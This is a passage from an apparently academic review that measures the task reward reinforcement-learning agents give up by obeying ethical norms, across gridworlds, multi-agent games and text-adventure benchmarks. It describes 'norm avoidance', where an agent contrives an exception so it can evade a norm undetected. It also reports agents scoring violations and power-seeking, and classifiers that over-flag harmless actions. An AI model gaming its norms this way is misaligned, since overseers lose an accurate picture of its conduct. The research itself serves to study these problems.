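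The taxi gains only 4.5 points by keeping a customer waiting so that it can claim to be late. It earns 145 points for the passenger at the parking spot and the delivery, and ends with 140.5, which fits nine fast steps. At normal speed, the same nine steps would leave it with 136 points.

The thesis calls this norm avoidance, meaning that the agent arranges for an exception to apply and then does what the norm was meant to prevent. In another of its examples, a system may buy electricity from the national grid only when its share of a common pool falls short, so it deliberately takes too little from the pool, buys cheap electricity and stores it until prices rise. Norm avoidance makes the reward lost to compliance look smaller without adding any violations, so readers can't detect it from the usual figures, task reward and violation count. The thesis proposes agents that rank avoiding such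 behaviour above earning reward. These agents would presumably give up the 4.5 points.

### Duties that interrupt, prohibitions that reroute

One would expect duties to help to reduce task reward more than prohibitions do, because they give the agent another place to go rather than only removing some of its routes. The results for the rescue vehicles fit this, as do two earlier experiments. In the Public Civility Game, taking the rubbish to the bin requires a longer detour than not throwing it at anyone, and Wu and Lin's car lost slightly more reward by rescuing people than by avoiding cats.

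*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* combines both kinds of norm in one world and shows why the pattern isn't reliable. A robot delivers a package across a narrow bridge. It must not push people off, and it should rescue anyone who falls into the water.

One robot learned from a weighted sum of the delivery reward and the ethical rewards. In 1,000 test episodes, it made all 1,000 deliveries, pushed nobody off the bridge and rescued someone in all 874 episodes that needed a rescue. It had learned where a passer-by would fall in, and waited there before delivering its package. The duty to rescue didn't reduce the number of deliveries, but that number doesn't reflect any delay, because late deliveries count the same as early ones.

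If the robot always begins at its starting point, a weight of 0.53 on the ethical rewards is enough to make rescuing the best policy. For rescuing to be the best policy from every position, the weight has to be 3.56, because the robot may be right beside the delivery point and have to turn back with its reward one step away. An agent can plan its route around a prohibition it knows in advance, but a duty can arise when the agent has almost finished its task.

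The prohibition caused the largest loss in the thesis. In a version with two bridges, a person permanently blocks the shorter one. A robot that learned its route without the prohibition, and was given a run-time filter only afterwards, kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and delivered 0 packages in 1,000 episodes. A robot trained with the filter used the other bridge and delivered all 1,000.

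A third robot, which reasons explicitly about its duties, gave rescue strict priority over the delivery and the ban on pushing. It also made every delivery and rescued the person in all 631 episodes in which someone fell in. But it pushed someone off the bridge in 44 episodes, exactly those in which it detected a conflict between rescuing and not pushing. The weighted robot avoided this by waiting one step for the bridge to clear, because it had learned that it would still reach the person in the water in time. A duty that interrupts the task can therefore also lead an agent to violate other norms if it treats every rescue as equally urgent.

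Interruptions reduce task reward most when the task consists of spending time somewhere. In the burning-room experiment of Peschl and colleagues, an agent that saved nearly everyone lost an estimated 40 per cent of its time at the fire extinguisher, and so the same share of its task reward. The bridge robot made similar interruptions but lost no deliveries. How much task reward an agent loses by following a duty thus depends mainly on how much spare time the task allows, while the loss from a prohibition depends mainly on whether the agent knows another way to its goal.

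### Do designers choose the cost?

One could object that we can learn little about norms from these losses, because designers determine them by choosing the reward numbers. If the taxi lost 10 points per step instead of 1, it would lose many more points on every detour.

Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, provide some evidence for this objection. They used Q-learning to train simulated drones for three kinds of mission on 20 by 20 grids, five for each mission. One drone drops aid in a disaster area and should fly over the places that need it most. Another crosses a game reserve and should not scare the animals. The third takes a defibrillator to a patient in cardiac arrest. For each grid, a programmer tried five sets of reward numbers. The researchers compared the resulting drones with one whose rewards came from a published scientific model, such as a formula for the patient's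 chance of survival.

The drones with hand-set numbers behaved very differently from one another. In the game reserve, they often disturbed wildlife despite the penalty, while the drone with modelled rewards disturbed none on any of the five grids. In the disaster area, the drone with modelled rewards relieved more total damage than the average drone with hand-set numbers on four of the five grids, but the best drone with hand-set numbers sometimes relieved more.

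The point values could explain the failures in the reserve. The programmer's first version subtracted 10 points for disturbing animals and awarded 100 for reaching the destination, with a discount factor of 0.9. If animals occupy the last square before the destination, a two-step detour reduces the discounted reward for arriving from 90 points to 72.9. The drone would lose 17.1 points to avoid a 10-point penalty, so it flies over the animals. The best version subtracted 50 points for disturbing animals and awarded only 10 for arriving, so the same detour reduces the reward by less than 2 points.

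The choice of method mattered least in the defibrillator mission. The modelled drone only equalled the best hand-set one there, probably because the shortest route serves both the patient and the task. A penalty of 1 point per step was enough. The study shows that the ethical reward values change behaviour, but it does not show how much task reward is lost through compliance, because Rigley and colleagues did not report that loss or train a drone without ethical rewards.

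The objection is right about losses in points and percentages calculated from them. It applies less to outcomes that don't depend on the scoring, such as whether the rescue vehicle reaches the victim in time or how many extra steps a detour takes. If a norm puts the victim out of reach, changing the rewards won't make the rescue possible, and a given detour adds the same number of steps whatever the penalty per step.

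Designers can still affect the result through how they build the world, even without changing a reward number. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, a time penalty for hazards, which changes how long a move takes, turned a loss of 18.9 points from following the norm into a gain of 8.7. Nearly all of this change came from the amoral agent, whose completion rate differed by 27.4 points between the versions, while the deontic agent's differed by 0.2. The penalty therefore mainly affected how well an agent could do by breaking the norm.

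The rule for ending an episode can itself reduce task reward. In the bridge world, the episode ends when the robot delivers its package. When someone needed rescuing, the weighted robot stepped around a delivery point right next to it, because delivering first would have ended the episode before the rescue. A real robot could deliver the package and then go on to the rescue.

Some of these choices can be based on measurements. Engineers could measure how much a flooded street slows a rescue vehicle, and Rigley and colleagues base the value of a minute's delay on cardiac arrest data. In their formula, survival is about 55 per cent after one minute and 37 per cent after two. But they set the reward for reaching the destination, 50 points, by hand.

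## Gridworlds with several agents: who pays and who gains

The rescue vehicle gives up time, but the victims it saves aren't agents with their own task reward. When several agents earn reward in the same world, the points one agent loses by following a norm may go to another, so a single figure for lost reward can be misleading.

### Individual and collective cost

Suppose two agents gather apples, and one is much better at it. A norm tells them to share.

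| Case | Strong agent | Weak agent | Total | Worst-off agent | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 30 | 6 | 36 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Sharing | 22 | 14 | 36 | 14 | 0.22 |
| Sharing that takes time away from gathering | 20 | 12 | 32 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Strong agent stops gathering at 6 apples | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

The individual cost is one agent's compliance cost. The collective cost is the fall in total welfare (the sum of all the agents' rewards). In the second row, the strong agent loses 8 apples (27 per cent) and the weak agent gains 8, so the collective cost is zero. In the third row, the strong agent loses 10 and the weak agent gains 6, so the collective cost is 4.

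The usual measure of inequality is the Gini index. For n agents with rewards x₁ to xₙ and an average reward of x̄, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{x}}$$

The index is 0 when all agents earn the same. With two agents it can't exceed 0.5, so some researchers multiply it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of agents, to make the maximum 1. The table uses this corrected index, which for two agents is the difference between their rewards divided by the total. In the last row it falls to 0 although no agent has gained an apple, so a fall in inequality doesn't show that a norm has helped anyone.

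### The Ethical Gathering Game

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, extended their method of calculating penalty weights to environments with several agents. Their test world is a grid of 12 squares, three of which grow apples. Two agents each need 10 apples to survive, and when both step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. Either agent can put apples into a shared donation box or take them out.

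The ethical reward adds 0.7 points, before weighting, when an agent with more than 10 apples donates one and the box has room. It subtracts 1 point when an agent that already has enough takes one. The researchers compared these agents with baseline agents that learned from the task reward alone. The table shows the average number of apples at the end of 50 test runs of 400 steps each.

| Donation box | Efficient agent | Other agent | Left in the box | Both survive | Inequality |
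|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agents | 34.5 | 8.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Holds 1 apple | 27.5 | 15.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Holds 5 apples | 21.4 | 15.1 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Holds 15 apples | 14.6 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

With the smallest box, the norm left the efficient agent with 7 fewer apples (20 per cent) and the other agent with 7 more, so their total did not fall. With the largest box, the efficient agent ended with 19.9 fewer (58 per cent). The other agent gained only 3.9 of these, and most of the rest stayed in the box.

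Both agents always survived with the smallest box, so the larger boxes saved no one. They reduced inequality but left both agents with fewer apples. The less efficient agent also donates its surplus while the box has room, and agents receive the ethical reward for each donation whether or not anyone needs the apple.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also trained agents that gave the ethical reward strict priority. With the box that holds five apples, both agents still survived, but the efficient agent ended with about 5 fewer apples than under the weighted reward. The researchers expected some loss because they had applied a single-agent algorithm to a world with two learners, where the algorithm may settle on a poor joint policy.

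### Five agents on a larger map

Apple counts leave out part of the task reward, because agents also lose 1 point per step until they have enough apples to survive. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) reports the full task reward for each agent. The researchers put five agents on a 16 by 32 map, raised the survival threshold to 15 apples and used a box that holds 10. Two agents are efficient, while the other three often fail to pick up the apples they reach.

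| Agent | No ethical reward | Ethical weight 2.6 | Ethical weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 (efficient) | −92.8 | −124.6 | −138.0 |
| Agent 5 (efficient) | −125.3 | −138.0 | −164.7 |
| Agent 1 | −498.9 | −294.1 | −319.9 |
| Agent 2 | −499.5 | −323.5 | −335.4 |
| Agent 4 | −498.6 | −262.0 | −265.3 |
| Total | −1,715.1 | −1,142.2 | −1,223.2 |
| All five survive | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At a weight of 2.6, the two efficient agents each lost reward, 44 points in total, while the other three gained 617, so the group gained 573 points overall. The gain was this large because a few donated apples can lift an agent over the survival threshold and end its penalty of 1 point per step. With a smaller penalty, the same donations would have raised the total much less.

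At a weight of 10, the efficient agents lost 84 points, nearly twice as many, and the others gained slightly less. The efficient agents' ethical rewards correspond to about 30 and 22 donations per episode, almost the same as at the lower weight, so the extra loss didn't come from giving more away. It may have come from poorer training, since large weights can destabilise learning and lead agents to neglect their own task. This risk is part of the reason Mayoral-Macau and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient weight.

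### Rewarding help for the worst-off

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) presents agents called RAWL·E, designed around maximin, the philosopher John Rawls's principle that the worst-off should come first. Four agents forage for berries, which they can eat or throw to one another. In the "allotment" version, each agent can harvest only its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. In the "capabilities" version, tall agents can see only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground.

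Each agent's well-being is an estimate of how long it can live on its health and the berries it carries. A RAWL·E agent earns 0.4 points when its action raises the lowest well-being in the group, and loses 0.4 points when it could have raised it but did not.

The only baseline is a society of DQN agents that already earn 0.5 points for each berry they throw to another agent. The experiment therefore measures what maximin adds to a reward for sharing, and the difference from purely selfish agents could be larger. Woodgate and colleagues cut the RAWL·E agents' reward for finding or eating a berry from 1 point to 0.8, so that the extra points from maximin wouldn't automatically make them look better. The two societies receive different rewards for the same acts, so the researchers compare well-being and berries eaten instead of task reward.

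| Average over 2,000 episodes | Allotment: baseline | Allotment: RAWL·E | Capabilities: baseline | Capabilities: RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Inequality of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |
| Fewest berries eaten by one agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |

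The lowest well-being rose by 51 per cent in the allotments version and 32 per cent in the capabilities version, and inequality fell in both. The differences in total berries eaten and in the fewest eaten by any one agent were not statistically significant.

The results don't include separate figures for the best-off agent, so they can't rule out that it lost berries to the two in the middle. Together, the three agents other than the worst-off (total well-being minus the lowest) gained about 5 points in the allotments and stayed level in the capabilities version. The total, minimum and Gini index for the allotments suggest that the best-off agent ate about six berries instead of seven. This is weak evidence, because a Gini index averaged over many episodes doesn't exactly describe a typical episode.

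The published settings also don't fit the results. An agent that starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 per step can't starve within the 50-step limit, yet some episodes ended early because all four agents had died. The comparison between societies may still hold, but the absolute figures are hard to interpret.

### Combining several principles

*Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) reports how the best-off agent fared. Its PriENE agents combine egoism, represented by the task reward, with three principles about the group. Utilitarianism favours a higher total, maximin favours a higher minimum, and egalitarianism favours smaller differences from the average. After each action, the agent receives a positive or negative signal for each of these three principles, depending on whether the action made things better or worse by that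 principle. It adds the average of these signals to its task reward.

Each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful. The researchers compared PriENE with four societies that each followed a single principle, over 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps.

| Average per episode | Egoist | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | PriENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total berries | 69.12 | 77.14 | 79.51 | 65.82 | 78.64 |
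| Best-off agent's berries | 35.48 | 42.90 | 37.95 | 29.28 | 35.00 |
| Worst-off agent's berries | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Inequality | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Steps survived | 95.08 | 100.55 | 106.20 | 94.83 | 106.85 |

The best-off agent in the PriENE society had only 0.48 fewer berries (1 per cent) than the best-off agent in the egoist society, while the worst-off had 36 per cent more and the total was 14 per cent higher. Most of the increase in the total came from longer episodes, since berries per step rose by only about 1 per cent. The trade-off was clearer in the egalitarian society, where the best-off agent had 6.2 fewer berries (17 per cent) than in the egoist society, the worst-off had 1.17 more and the total was 5 per cent lower.

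PriENE beat each single-principle society on that principle's own measure. It had less inequality than the egalitarian society, a higher minimum than the maximin society and a higher total than the utilitarian one. But the egalitarian society had the highest minimum, and the maximin society the highest total. Agents that follow one principle are evidently not very good at maximising its measure, perhaps because the signal records only whether an action helped, not by how much. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and give no spread, so the difference in inequality between 0.37 and 0.38 may be due to chance.

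### Unpaid work in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each agent does best by acting selfishly, but all of them do worse if everyone is selfish. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) studied three such games in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. They gave agents additional rewards that depend on how the others are doing, rather than imposing explicit norms. These rewards can lead an agent to do work for the group that earns it no task reward.

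In the game Escape Room, an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever. If at least three of the five agents pull it at once, the door opens and every agent at the door earns 10 points. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever, so they all earned 0. Several groups with social rewards reached the best possible total, 17 points, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. Those three each lost 1 point compared with selfish agents, while the other two each gained 10.

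In Clean Up, five agents eat apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Benevolent agents, whose reward rises with the average outcome of the others, ate the most apples, 1,530 in total. The richest agent ate about a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. The two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

Another group learned from a reward that penalized being ahead of or behind the others. These agents shared the cleaning and ate about 270 apples each. Their total was about 12 per cent lower than the benevolent group's, but their poorest agent ate 270 more apples than the poorest benevolent agent, while their richest ate roughly 240 fewer than the richest benevolent agent.

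Aversion to inequality can also reduce the group's total reward. In Commons Harvest, agents can fire a beam that takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter. When Mohamed and colleagues let inequality-averse agents see each other's true rewards, the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and their total fell to −1,935 points.

### Following a norm when others don't

In each of these societies, all the agents learn from the same kind of added reward. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) points out that designers can't guarantee that other agents will share an ethical agent's preferences, or consider ethics at all.

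An experiment can measure a loss in reward if one agent adopts the norm and a gain if both do. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. An agent that follows a norm to cooperate therefore earns 2 points less than it would by defecting if its partner cooperates, and 1 point less if its partner defects. But if both agents switch from defecting to cooperating, each gains 2 points.

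Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues designed their ethical reward so that donating is the best choice whatever the other agent does. When both agents have spare apples, no apples are nearby and the box has room, an agent with ethical weight w earns 0.7w − 1 points by donating and 0 by doing nothing. Donating therefore earns more than doing nothing at any weight above about 1.43, and the researchers calculated weights between 1.9 and 2.6.

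This keeps the agent donating but doesn't protect its apples. The ethical policy gives away every apple beyond the tenth while the box has room. A partner that ignored the norm and kept emptying the box could hold the donor to about 10 apples, 71 per cent below the efficient baseline agent's 34.5. The researchers didn't test such a pair, so this figure is calculated from the rules. Woodgate and Ajmeri list societies whose agents follow different principles as future work.

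There is some evidence that norm-following agents can change how other agents behave. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) describes mixed populations in which certain types of moral agent steered selfish ones towards cooperation. Agents can also protect themselves by making their cooperation conditional. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built agents that begin by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation and then try to return to mutual cooperation. They showed in theory and experiments that such agents can maintain cooperation.

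Conditional cooperation suits norms about sharing among the agents themselves but fits poorly with norms that protect outsiders. If a rescue vehicle stopped helping victims because other vehicles ignored them, it would recover the reward it had lost by helping, but the victims would be worse off.

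## Text adventures that score both points and harm

Game designers set the points in text adventures, whereas in most of the gridworlds the researchers who measured the lost reward had also decided how many points each action earned. One text-adventure benchmark has 25 games and another has 134, so a result doesn't depend on the layout of a single maze. Researchers still decide which acts count as harmful and which games to include.

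### Labelling the source code

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the morally significant events in 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s. The player solves puzzles by typing commands. A team of students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking where these events happen. Because they labelled the code, the labels also cover scenes that few players reach.

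Each label records whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder has a severity of 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An act counts as bad if it has a bad aspect, even if the circumstances might justify it. The immorality score adds up the severities of all the bad acts towards others in an episode. Completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent earns:

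$$P = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\max} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

The plain agent, CALM, uses a language model to propose commands and a Q-learning network to choose among them. To discourage harm, Hendrycks and colleagues added another language model that had learned from short everyday scenarios labelled for whether they were morally acceptable. It reads each proposed command a as a sentence beginning with "I" and gives it an immorality score f(a). If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the program subtracts 10 from the command's Q-value in the current context c:

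$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbf{1}\,[\,f(a) > \tau\,]$$

The deduction is large enough to effectively ban the command. The researchers call this method an artificial conscience. It works like a run-time filter that is also active during training.

The researchers trained each agent from five starting points in every game, the latest of which was 80 per cent of the way through an expert's solution, with at most 100 actions per episode. They also tested a conscience that used the games' own labels instead of the language model's judgement, and agents that lost 0.5 points of reward for each immoral act.

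| Agent | Completion | Immorality per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.88% | 2.75 |
| Plain | 3.68% | 3.13 |
| Penalty, judged by the language model | 3.68% | 2.15 |
| Conscience, judged by the language model | 3.64% | 1.90 |
| Penalty, using the games' labels | 3.64% | 1.26 |
| Conscience, using the games' labels | 3.52% | 0.13 |
| Human expert | 100% | 14.12 |

Compared with the plain agent, the agent with the language-model conscience scored 39 per cent lower on immorality and about 1 per cent lower on completion. (The paper's text gives the reduction in immorality as 64 per cent, which doesn't match its tables.) With perfect labels, the conscience reduced immorality by 96 per cent, and the agent lost about 4 per cent of its points.

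### Why the agents lost so few points

Many harmful acts in these games earn no points, so an agent can avoid them without lowering its score. *Starcross* is the clearest example. The plain agent had its highest immorality score there, 10.76, and finished with slightly fewer points than it started with. Adding the conscience lowered the immorality score to 1.47. *Starcross* and *Moonmist* together account for about half of the total reduction in immorality. In the other 23 games, immorality fell by 26 per cent on average.

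Completion also changed a lot in individual games, which the average does not show. With the language model's conscience, the agent earned more points in 13 games, fewer in 11 and the same in one. It lost 59 per cent of its points in *Ballyhoo* and doubled them in *Enchanter*. Some of this variation probably comes from chance differences in training, which largely cancel out over 25 games. But following the norm may still greatly reduce reward in particular games. In *Zork I*, the agent with perfect labels earned less than half as many points as the plain agent.

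Hendrycks and colleagues found that 17.2 per cent of the rewarded actions in experts' solutions to the games were immoral, even though the experts took few unnecessary immoral actions. An agent that refused those actions would have to find another route or lose the points, including any later points that depended on the actions.

### Points and power in MACHIAVELLI

Pan and colleagues released the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023. It has 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes in total, and the agent chooses actions from a list instead of typing commands. The labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, such as deception, stealing and killing. They also cover disutility, meaning harm to other characters' well-being, and four kinds of power (physical, economic, social, and influence over others' well-being).

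Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, retested the benchmark's main types of agent on ten games. They trained a separate Q-learning agent on each game for 50,000 steps. They trained the conscience agent the same way, but lowered the Q-values of actions that a language model predicted to be immoral, harmful to well-being or power-seeking. Two further agents used LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model that had no training on the games. One was prompted to score points and the other to behave morally.

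The table gives points as a percentage of those available. The violation and power scores are relative to a random agent, which scores 100 on both.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Trained for reward | 29.67% | 162.1 | 163.7 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.65% | 105.7 | 106.3 |
| Language model, asked to score points | 12.84% | 103.6 | 101.0 |
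| Language model, asked to behave morally | 12.39% | 97.0 | 99.4 |

Training for reward raised violations to 62 per cent above the random level. The conscience removed about nine tenths of that increase and reduced points by 7 per cent. Because random play earns about 12 per cent of the points, the loss can also be measured against only the points the agent gained by training, which makes it 11 per cent.

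The moral prompt lowered the language model's violations by 6 per cent and its points by 4 per cent. These changes are little evidence of how many points compliance loses, because the model barely beat random play even without the moral prompt. The two prompts also differ in more than their moral instructions, since the moral one omits the list of achievements to aim for and has the model choose only by which action fits the good behaviour described. A capable player given this prompt might lose many more points.

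### Steering an agent that has finished training

Mujtaba and colleagues also developed a way to steer a trained agent without retraining it. They trained a classifier for each kind of harm on other games in the benchmark. During play, the classifier scores every available action, and the program mixes the resulting probabilities with those of the trained agent:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

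α sets the classifier's share of each decision, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The researchers steered each agent away from one kind of harm at a time and averaged the results. They also steered agents towards harm to test whether the method could reverse earlier moral training. Together, the two sets of results help explain the lost points.

| α | Away from harm: points | Away from harm: violations | Towards harm: points | Towards harm: violations |
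|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.67% | 162.1 | 29.67% | 162.1 |
| 0.2 | 19.2% | 106.0 | 19.3% | 107.8 |
| 0.4 | 16.7% | 101.8 | 17.1% | 109.3 |
| 0.6 | 14.9% | 99.0 | 15.6% | 109.8 |
| 0.8 | 13.0% | 96.4 | 14.4% | 109.8 |

At α = 0.2, agents steered away from harm lost 35 per cent of their points, but agents steered towards harm lost just as many. Most of this loss therefore can't be due to obeying a norm. Disturbing the trained policy probably caused it, because a fifth of the probability comes from a classifier that doesn't take points into account. At that rate, the chance of following the trained policy for ten choices in a row is about 11 per cent.

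The disturbance also accounts for much of the fall in violations, since they dropped by about a third even when the researchers steered agents towards harm. At higher settings the direction of steering matters more, especially for the kind of harm the classifier targets. At α = 0.8, agents steered away from deception had a deception score of 71 and agents steered towards it had 159, compared with 142 without steering. A meaningless classifier would be a better control, because steering towards harm might lose points for reasons other than the disturbance.

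Steering the conscience agent had a similar effect. At α = 0.2, its points fell from 27.65 to 18.3 per cent, while its violation score fell only from 105.7 to 104.0. Mujtaba and colleagues present steering as a way to avoid slow retraining. It reduced violations below the unsteered conscience agent's level, but that agent achieved most of the reduction while giving up far fewer points.

### How far the agents were from the ideal

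An ideal agent would earn every point and commit no violations. All of these agents earned less than 30 per cent of the points. An oracle agent that used the benchmark's own labels to avoid harm had the lowest violation score, 82.3, but earned only 13.1 per cent of the points. It targeted one kind of harm at a time, so other kinds remained. The ideal may be impossible, because in some scenes every option is a violation, and some achievements require a violation.

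The conscience agent has the best combination of points and violations on the trade-off curve. It earned 2 percentage points less of the available score than the reward-trained agent, and its violation score was 56 lower. The fully steered agent (α = 1) earned 11.9 per cent, almost 16 percentage points less than the conscience agent, and its violation score was 94.7, only 11 lower. For each unit of reduction in the violation score, moving from the conscience agent to the fully steered agent therefore loses about 40 times as much task reward as moving from the reward-trained agent to the conscience agent.

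The agents steered at intermediate settings score well below what a mix of the conscience agent and the fully steered agent would score with the same violations. Using the conscience agent in 65 per cent of games and the fully steered agent in the rest would match the violations at α = 0.4 and earn about 22 per cent of the points instead of 16.7. The designer would have to train the conscience agent, though, and steering is meant to avoid that training.

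### Whether the harm scores are reliable

Language models guide many of these agents, and the models' judgements can be wrong. The model used as an artificial conscience in the Infocom games was right on only 63.4 per cent of a hard set of moral questions. It also judges each command from the text of the command alone, with no information about the scene or what happens next.

The morality model's errors seem mainly to have allowed harm, since replacing the model with perfect labels removed most of the remaining immorality without raising completion. But a model can also reduce reward by wrongly condemning harmless actions. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a version that had no threshold and instead lowered each command's Q-value in proportion to its immorality score. Harmless commands could then lose value too, and completion fell by 16 per cent even though immorality remained higher than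 with the threshold.

The classifiers used for steering found about 90 per cent of the harmful actions on average, but most of the actions they flagged were harmless. Going by the published accuracy figures, about 11 per cent of the actions flagged as killing and about 6 per cent of those flagged as stealing were labelled as such. These percentages don't show how many points the agents lost to false alarms, because steering compares the scores of the available actions and doesn't use a cut-off. Agents that avoid harmless actions are over-complying, and better classifiers might let them recover some of the lost reward.

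The final harm scores come from the benchmarks' labels, not from the models that guide the agents. Mujtaba and colleagues describe the MACHIAVELLI labels they used as the combined judgement of several experts. Errors in these labels would change the number of violations counted but not the points the agent lost, so readers might misjudge how much harm it avoided by giving up those points.

Adding up labels can also mislead. In the Infocom games, two thefts count for more than one murder. In MACHIAVELLI, agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games offer these as milder alternatives. An agent can therefore become much less dangerous while its number of violations hardly changes.

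Some published scores are also inconsistent. Mujtaba and colleagues report a physical harm score of 62 for the fully steered agent in one table and 91 in another. The baseline's violations vary widely between games, and its trespassing score averages 197 with a standard deviation of 325. With only ten games, a few unusual ones can greatly affect the averages.

The ten games come from a test set of 30 that the benchmark's designers chose because agents trained for reward behaved badly in them, so the full set of 134 games might show less conflict between points and harm.

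### Agents that finish little of a game

An agent that earns less than 4 per cent of the points has little reward to lose. The conscience may have seemed to reduce reward very little because the agents got stuck before reaching the puzzles that require harm. The later starting points only partly solve this problem, since an agent that starts near the end still earns only the first few points available from there.

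If this explained the whole result, the loss should be larger in games where the agent does better, but it wasn't in the seven Infocom games where the plain agent completed more than 5 per cent. In those games the plain agent averaged 7.7 per cent completion, and the agent with the language model's conscience averaged 7.8 per cent with 44 per cent less immorality. However, even the plain agent's best completion was only 12 per cent. The larger loss in MACHIAVELLI, where the reward-trained agent earned 30 per cent of the points, fits the objection better, although the games and agents are different.

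More recent language models get much further in the Infocom games. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) let models play for 500 steps and return to any earlier point. They replaced the built-in scores with checkpoints for essential puzzles, because the games often award points for exploring rather than for advancing the main story. In some runs, the models received Infocom's official hint booklets. The harm score again adds up the severity of harmful acts.

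| Model | No clues: progress | No clues: harm | With clues: progress | With clues: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 37.8% | 17.2 | 70.0% | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 33.9% | 19.1 | 68.0% | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 31.2% | 30.4 | 61.4% | 31.4 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 30.9% | 18.7 | 60.4% | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 23.2% | 15.9 | 60.6% | 25.6 |

The study doesn't measure how much reward these models would lose by following norms, though the loss could be large. The prompt told every model to finish the game and didn't mention morality, so there is no norm-following agent to compare with the baseline. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* doesn't give this comparison either. It reports an average of 33.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 on safety tests that include MACHIAVELLI and the TextQuests harm score, but the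 average excludes game points.

The differences between models still suggest that much of the harm is unnecessary for progress. With clues, o3 and Grok 4 made almost the same progress, but o3's harm score was 45 per cent lower. The clues also nearly doubled o3's progress, while its harm score fell slightly.

Playing for longer raised harm scores proportionally more than progress. When Phan and colleagues extended the runs without clues from 500 steps to 800, GPT-5's progress rose by 9 per cent and its harm score by 52 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's progress rose by a similar proportion, but its harm score rose to two and a half times its level at 500 steps. A model that avoided the harmful acts in the extra steps could have lost at most the small amount of progress it made in them. None of these experiments measured how much progress a capable model would lose by refusing the harmful acts needed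 to finish a game.
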